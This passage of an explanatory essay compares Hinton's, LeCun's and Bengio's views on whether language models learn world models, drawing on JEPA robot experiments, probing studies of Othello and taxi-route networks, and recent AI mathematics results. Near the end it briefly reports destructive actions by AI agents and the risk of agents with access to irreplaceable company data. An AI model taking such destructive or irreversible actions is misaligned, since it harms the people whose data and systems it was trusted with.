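2. A network called an encoder turns the damaged copy into a representation. Another encoder does the same for the full clip.
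3. A third network, the predictor, takes the representation of the damaged copy and predicts the representation of the full clip.
4. Training adjusts the weights to make the difference between the prediction and the real representation smaller.

The system never has to fill in the missing pixels. Suppose the clip shows a glass rolling off a table while a tree moves in the wind outside the window. The encoder can drop the movement of each leaf, which nobody could predict, and keep the position of the glass. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun compared this to the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure of a gas to its temperature and leaves out the position of every molecule.

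The difficulty is collapse. If the encoders output the same numbers for every clip, the predictor is always right and the system has learned nothing. Researchers first prevented this by also training on pairs of unrelated images and pushing their representations apart. More recent systems use other methods. In one of them, the encoder for the full clip is a slowly updated copy of the other encoder. Another method adds a penalty to the training error:

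error = (predicted representation − actual representation)² + λ · penalty

The penalty is small when the representations of different inputs spread out in a bell-shaped cloud, and large when they bunch together. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts.

### Planning with goals and guardrails

To plan, the predictor also needs an action as input. It then becomes a world model in LeCun's strict sense, and objective-driven AI uses it to search. The system proposes many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and gives each a cost:

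cost = distance between the predicted final state and the goal + penalties for breaking constraints

The system keeps the best-scoring sequences, tries variations on them, and repeats. Then it carries out the first action or the first few, observes the result and plans again. Engineers have planned rocket trajectories in much this way since the 1960s, but they wrote down the equations of motion, whereas LeCun wants the system to learn its model from video. At the debate with Brown, he compared the constraints, which would include safety, to the social inhibitions that evolution has given people.

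Longer tasks need plans at several levels. In LeCun's usual example, a man in a New York office wants to get to Paris. He plans to go to the airport and catch a flight, then works out how to reach the street, and finally how to get out of his chair. He can't plan every muscle movement in advance, partly because he doesn't know how long he will wait for a taxi. An LLM can already write the upper levels of such a plan. But LeCun told Fridman in 2024 that a system would have to learn the right levels for itself, and that "nobody really knows how to do this in AI".

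### What the prototypes can do

The largest published test of these ideas on real robots is Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-wrote. The researchers trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with records of its movements. They used the system to control arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data, giving it a photograph of the desired result as its goal. For comparison, they ran Octo, a model that learns to imitate recorded robot movements. Each system had ten trials per task in each laboratory.

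| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

In a second comparison, Assran and colleagues planned the robot's actions with Cosmos, a model that generates video. Planning each action took four minutes, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and the robot never succeeded in placing a cup or a box. This supports LeCun's objection to predicting pixels, though not conclusively. Cosmos was so slow that the researchers tested only a tenth as many candidate actions with it, and they knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with it.

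The researchers also gave the robots a lot of help. For the placing tasks, they supplied photographs of the intermediate stages, such as the object in the gripper, so the system didn't have to work out the stages itself. They tried several camera positions by hand until one worked. The only constraint they describe on the search is a limit of about 13 centimetres on each movement, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether guardrails would keep a more capable system safe.

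Their predictions also became less accurate the further ahead they went, because each prediction became the input to the next. LeCun criticizes LLMs for the same accumulation of errors, and Sawtell-Rickson had already pointed out that it affects world models in general. V-JEPA 2 uses a new camera image after every action to reduce these errors. An LLM agent does something similar when it runs a program and reads the error message.

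*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), another paper LeCun co-authored, made the design much smaller and simpler. The model has 15 million weights, trains in a few hours on a single graphics chip, and uses the bell-shaped penalty to avoid collapse. The team tested it on four simulated tasks, with 10,000 to 20,000 recorded episodes for each: pushing a T-shaped block into position, moving a cube with a robot arm, steering a two-jointed arm, and walking a dot through a door into another room. On the block task, its success rate was 18% higher than that of the closest earlier JEPA. It planned up to 48 times faster than a rival built on a large ready-made image encoder, though the rival did slightly better with the cube. Both the earlier JEPA and the rival did better than LeWorldModel on the two-room task, the simplest one, perhaps because so simple a world doesn't fill the cloud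 that the penalty is meant to produce.

The researchers also tested whether the model had learned some physics. They used probes, small networks trained to read a fact from another network's internal activations, and could recover the block's position almost perfectly. They then borrowed a method from studies of infants, who look longer at events that seem impossible. When an object suddenly jumped to another place, the model's prediction error rose sharply. When an object only changed colour, the rise was smaller and not statistically significant. So the model had learned that objects don't suddenly change place, at least in these small worlds. But it plans only 25 time steps ahead, and it needs training data that already covers the situations it will meet.

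### AMI Labs and LeCun's forecasts

LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta after twelve years. According to The Decoder, his preference for open research and his doubts about LLMs had conflicted with the company's strategy. He is executive chairman of his new company, which is named after "advanced machine intelligence", his preferred term for the kind of intelligence that animals and people have. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that the company had $1.03 billion in funding by June 2026 and that new papers from LeCun's circle showed current models to be brittle.

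AMI Labs has disclosed little. V-JEPA 2 is Meta's work, and the LeWorldModel researchers list universities and a Samsung laboratory as their affiliations. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article from September, names AMI Labs as a leading example. The secrecy is awkward for LeCun, who told Manyika that an advance nobody publishes isn't research, "because you can fool yourself". By that standard, the company's funding shows only that investors believe in his approach.

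LeCun has made several testable forecasts. In March 2024 he told Fridman that many systems would learn to plan their answers over the next few years, but that their design would be "extremely different" from autoregressive LLMs. Reasoning models now work through problems before answering, but they are still autoregressive LLMs, so he was right about the ability and has so far been wrong about the design. At the World Economic Forum, while still at Meta, he predicted another revolution in AI within a few years. In December 2025 he said of the plan to reach superintelligence by scaling up LLMs, "It's just never going to work" (The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025)). He also told the audience at the Brown debate that progress in LLMs was saturating, which looks wrong after the advances of 2026. He has kept up his criticism, telling a crowd at Brown University in April that "AI sucks" (Brown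 University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026)) and still calling LLMs a dead end in July (Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026)).

The dishwasher forecast is the most concrete, but it may be hard to judge. LeCun doesn't count an LLM with added search as a pure LLM, so he could also say that a robot using an LLM along with other parts doesn't count as one. When Fridman suggested that a JEPA might handle the physical movements while an LLM on top did the high-level reasoning, LeCun answered "Sure". Assran and colleagues have already paired a JEPA with an LLM, connecting V-JEPA 2 to one so that it could answer questions about videos.

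## Do experiments and newer models favour Hinton, LeCun or Bengio's position between them?

Researchers can't inspect an LLM as completely as Hinton could inspect his 1985 network, but they can train a smaller model of the same type on a world they know exactly, such as a board game or a street map, and check what it represents. Hinton's account requires a network to learn about the situation the tokens describe, while LeCun says autoregressive models have no world model to plan with. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, still calls the question contested. It is hard to settle partly because each experiment tests a different sense of "world model".

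### A board learned from moves alone

In Othello, two players put black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) wrote each game as a sequence of tokens, one for the square played in each move. They trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next token, without giving it the rules or any information about the board.

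After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To test whether it had memorized games, the researchers trained another copy without the quarter of all possible games that start with one particular move out of the four possible openings. The error rate was still 0.02%.

Next they trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong. Similar probes on an untrained network got about a quarter wrong.

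A probe can find information that the network itself never uses, so the researchers also edited the network's internal board. They adjusted the activations until the probe read one disc as the other colour, then let the network continue. If the network was using this board, it should now predict the moves that were legal on the edited version. Across 1,000 tests, it averaged 0.12 wrong or missing moves, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked even for positions that no legal game can reach, which couldn't have been in the training data.

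These probes were small neural networks, so they might have been powerful enough to compute the board themselves instead of reading it from the activations. Simpler, linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong about at least 20% of squares. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) traced these errors to the labels. The network records discs as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of whoever moves next, rather than as black or white. With those labels, a linear probe was right about 99.6% of squares, and the researchers could change a disc's owner in the network's representation by adding a vector to the activations.

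They also found that late in the game the network often computes the legal moves before it has finished computing the state of the board. It apparently uses shortcuts as well as a representation of the board, so Gelman's shallow patterns and Hinton's deeper representations can exist in the same network.

Othello-GPT has a world model in the sense that it keeps an accurate record of the present state of the board and uses it to make predictions. This is good evidence for Hinton's claim that prediction can force a network to learn what lies behind the tokens. But Othello-GPT doesn't simulate several moves and choose the best, as LeCun's planner would. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports similar results from seven language models trained on Othello, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. For text, *From Tokens to States* (2026) cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark's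 finding that Llama 2 represents geographic locations and dates in a similarly simple form.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Predicting legal moves well doesn't prove that a model has learned the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with an imaginary game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. A program that chooses columns at random, without using any information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

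Researchers trained networks on taxi routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns, such as north or south-west. Nearly 100% of the next turns the networks predicted were legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

The researchers then tested whether the networks were consistent. Two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination should have the same legal continuations. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1, and one trained on random walks scored 0.50. When the researchers drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets.

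This mattered when the researchers added detours. When they replaced 1% of the shortest-route network's turns with the legal turn it rated least likely, only 66% of its routes were valid. At 10%, only 6% were. The random-walk network did much better, with 74% of its routes still valid when random detours were made at three-quarters of its turns.

This seemed to show that even the better network had no proper map, but in *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the network's internal workings and found one.

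| Measure | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency score (Vafa and colleagues) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Intersections that can be read reliably from activations (Beckmann and colleagues) | 12.7% | 99.6% |
| Street connections that can be read from activations (Beckmann and colleagues) | 23.5% | 89.2% |

The random-walk network also used its map. When the researchers changed its internal position to a place one turn from the destination, it made the correct turn for that place in 93% of 200 tests, and it never did so without the edit. Its errors came from losing track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, and on a long ride far from the destination, the signal for the true position weakens, so the pattern for another intersection can become stronger. When the researchers strengthened the true signal, the share of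 test rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

Here, a world model is a map of how places connect. This is closer to LeCun's sense of the term because the map determines where each action leads. Vafa and colleagues were right that the network trained on shortest routes lacked such a map, but wrong about the other network, which had one and failed to use it. The difference between the two networks came from their training data, not from autoregression, which they shared.

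Some evidence supports LeCun's ideas about training, though. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes networks that learn to predict their own next internal state as well as the next token. In a comparison by Beckmann and colleagues, this training raised the share of readable street connections from 82% to 95%, but success with detours barely rose, from 77.5% to 78.5%.

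### Planetary orbits

A more demanding test asks for a law that explains the data and carries over to new problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of new orbits were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). The simulated planets obeyed Newton's law, by which the force between two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r is

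F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

The researchers trained the network further on examples of gravitational force, then searched for the formula that best described its answers. One result was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which makes no physical sense, and each of five samples of solar systems gave a different formula. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a simple method given the planets' true masses, positions and velocities. So the network had learned to predict how orbits continue without learning the law behind them.

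Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blamed the set-up. The earlier network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so at the start of training two neighbouring positions were as unrelated as any other pair. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise in training to make the network more robust. It then learned to fit ellipses to orbits, as Kepler had done. To get Newton's forces, they also had to limit how far back the network could look. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position depends on only its last two:

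r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM · r(t)/|r(t)|³ · Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of a sun of mass M. A network given the whole orbit can continue the curve without computing the pull, but one given only a small piece does better if it computes it.

This result helps both sides. The general type of network that underlies LLMs can learn a physical law, but the researchers had to stop representing positions as tokens and choose the restrictions that made the law useful. LeCun has long said that tokens suit language better than the physical world.

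### Do full-size LLMs use what they represent?

Most of these networks were small and were trained on only one kind of data. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested general-purpose LLMs on small worlds that first appeared in the prompt. Each world was a line or a grid with an unrelated word at every position. The prompt listed the words along a random walk, so a model could work out which were neighbours. It then gave examples of a rule, such as "go two steps down", and a new word to apply it to.

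In four openly available models, the internal representations of the words came to match the grid's layout. Yet the models did poorly on the task, reaching about 40% at best on the two-step rule. The reasoning models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 did better with lines, but their accuracy fell sharply with grids. The Gemini models did almost perfectly when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so they could follow the rule but had trouble forming a map they could use. Newer models may do better, and *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) argues that examples can get models to use such maps.

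Hinton can point out that the open models represent these new worlds. But someone who has learned a map and can't use it to go two steps down understands it poorly. Together with the taxi results, this suggests the argument should be less about whether LLMs have world models and more about how reliably they use them.

### What LeCun said in 2024, and what followed

In the May 2024 interview that Slashdot excerpted, LeCun said that LLMs had a very limited understanding of logic and "cannot reason in any reasonable definition of the term". Four months later, OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model. Companies train such models by running them on many problems and making the steps that led to correct answers more likely. By July 2025, reasoning models from OpenAI and Google had reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

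AI then solved much harder problems. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, list an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős that AI disproved in May 2026 and the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid motion, which OpenAI solved in September. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture that a basic logic puzzle called 3-SAT takes exponentially long to solve in the worst case.

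On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeros of a function closely connected to the prime numbers. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof is 17.4 million lines long.

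This case bears on LeCun's argument about compounding errors. If mistakes couldn't be repaired, a model would need an error rate below about one in 25 million lines to have an even chance of getting every line right. The model didn't have to be that accurate, because Lean rejects faulty steps.

LeCun says that an LLM with added search is no longer a pure LLM, and he could say the same of an LLM with a checker. He would have a point, because imitating text wasn't enough, and search and checking have mattered as much as he said. But an autoregressive language model still proposes the steps. If every LLM that succeeds at reasoning stops counting as an LLM, his claim can't be wrong, but it also gives no reason to replace LLMs.

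Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but said that it took months of expert human guidance and that current AI couldn't have done it alone. That is fair for this proof but less so for 3-SAT, where Anthropic reported that its model found the core algorithm with no human input. Marcus also complained that the Riemann proof runs to 250,000 pages. But on 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, an old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, with a counterexample.

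De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof should give people understanding and that these proofs don't. They may be right about the purpose of mathematics, but good reasoning can still produce a proof that people can't follow, so their objection doesn't show that LeCun's statement is correct. Systems built on LLMs now reason, by any ordinary definition.

### Why mathematics may be a special case

A better reply for LeCun is that mathematics and programming suit LLMs unusually well. Both consist of symbols, and a computer can easily check an answer, so a model can practise on millions of problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Yudkowsky means this as a warning, since AI research is largely testable too. But it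 also suggests that progress might be slower on tasks that are harder to test, such as loading a dishwasher, where each attempt takes a robot minutes and mistakes can break plates.

LeCun's case is strongest for the physical world, although the available tests are weaker evidence than they look. Vafa and colleagues gave the reasoning models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro an orbiting planet's positions at 450 moments and the force on it at ten of them, then asked for the other 440 force values. Most of the answers were poor, but the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, and the researchers tried only five solar systems.

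Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, tested 13 LLMs on written descriptions of rooms and furniture in simulated houses. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 89% in English on simple facts about objects, but about 23% on questions that required imagining the scene from another viewpoint or converting between directions. Every model showed a similar drop except the smallest, which did badly even on the simple facts. This drop looks like the missing spatial sense LeCun describes, but people who took a version of the test, also from text alone, scored 0% on the viewpoint questions in all eight languages. Pan and colleagues suggest that holding a whole room in memory from a description is too hard for people as well. Most of the models tested were small or more than a year old.

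Neither experiment involved a robot, and the mathematical results aren't evidence of whether an LLM could control one, so the advances of 2026 don't test LeCun's dishwasher forecast. But his alternative hasn't passed the dishwasher test either, since V-JEPA 2 only moved cups and boxes.

Predicting consequences also matters for agents that never touch a physical object. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that it matters most for irreversible actions, and reports destructive actions by AI agents. A model can be very good at proofs, where a failed attempt does no harm, and still be dangerous when it has access to the only copy of a company's data.

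### Where Bengio stands

Bengio's view of LLMs has long been between Hinton's and LeCun's. In a 2023 essay, he and Edward Hu argued that LLMs were good at fast, intuitive answers but weak at slow, deliberate reasoning. They proposed separating a system's world model, which holds its knowledge of how things work, from the inference machine that uses this knowledge to answer questions. An ordinary LLM learns both in the same weights. In chess, the world model would be the rules, which fit on a page, and inference would be working out a good move from them, which can take enormous computation.

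The experiments on world models fit Bengio's diagnosis well, because the models' knowledge was better than their inference. The random-walk taxi network had a good map but sometimes failed to use it, and the models that Lepori and colleagues tested represented a grid they couldn't navigate. But reasoning models have become much better at deliberate reasoning without the separate parts that Bengio and Hu proposed. Bengio was right about what LLMs lacked in 2023, and that ability has proved easier to add than LeCun's view would suggest.

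Bengio agrees with LeCun that AI should have an explicit world model, but he is much closer to Hinton on how soon machines might surpass people. In 2023 he gave a range of five to twenty years for superhuman AI. In July 2024 he answered critics who thought the danger too distant to worry about, arguing that nobody could rule out an early arrival and that laws and international agreements take years to prepare. This argument requires only a real chance that LLMs, or something built on them, will be enough to surpass people, so it doesn't depend on LLMs being the right design.

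Bengio also disagrees with LeCun about what a world model is for. LeCun wants a machine to use one to choose its actions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which Bengio co-wrote, proposes a system called Scientist AI that would use its world model to explain observations and answer questions, without goals of its own. To keep it from becoming an agent, the paper suggests a training objective that doesn't depend on interacting with the world, so the system gains nothing by influencing what happens. One intended use is to help researchers build even smarter systems more safely.

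AI companies have instead built agents. If LeCun's world models work as he hopes, they would make those agents better at planning, which would give Bengio more reason to worry.
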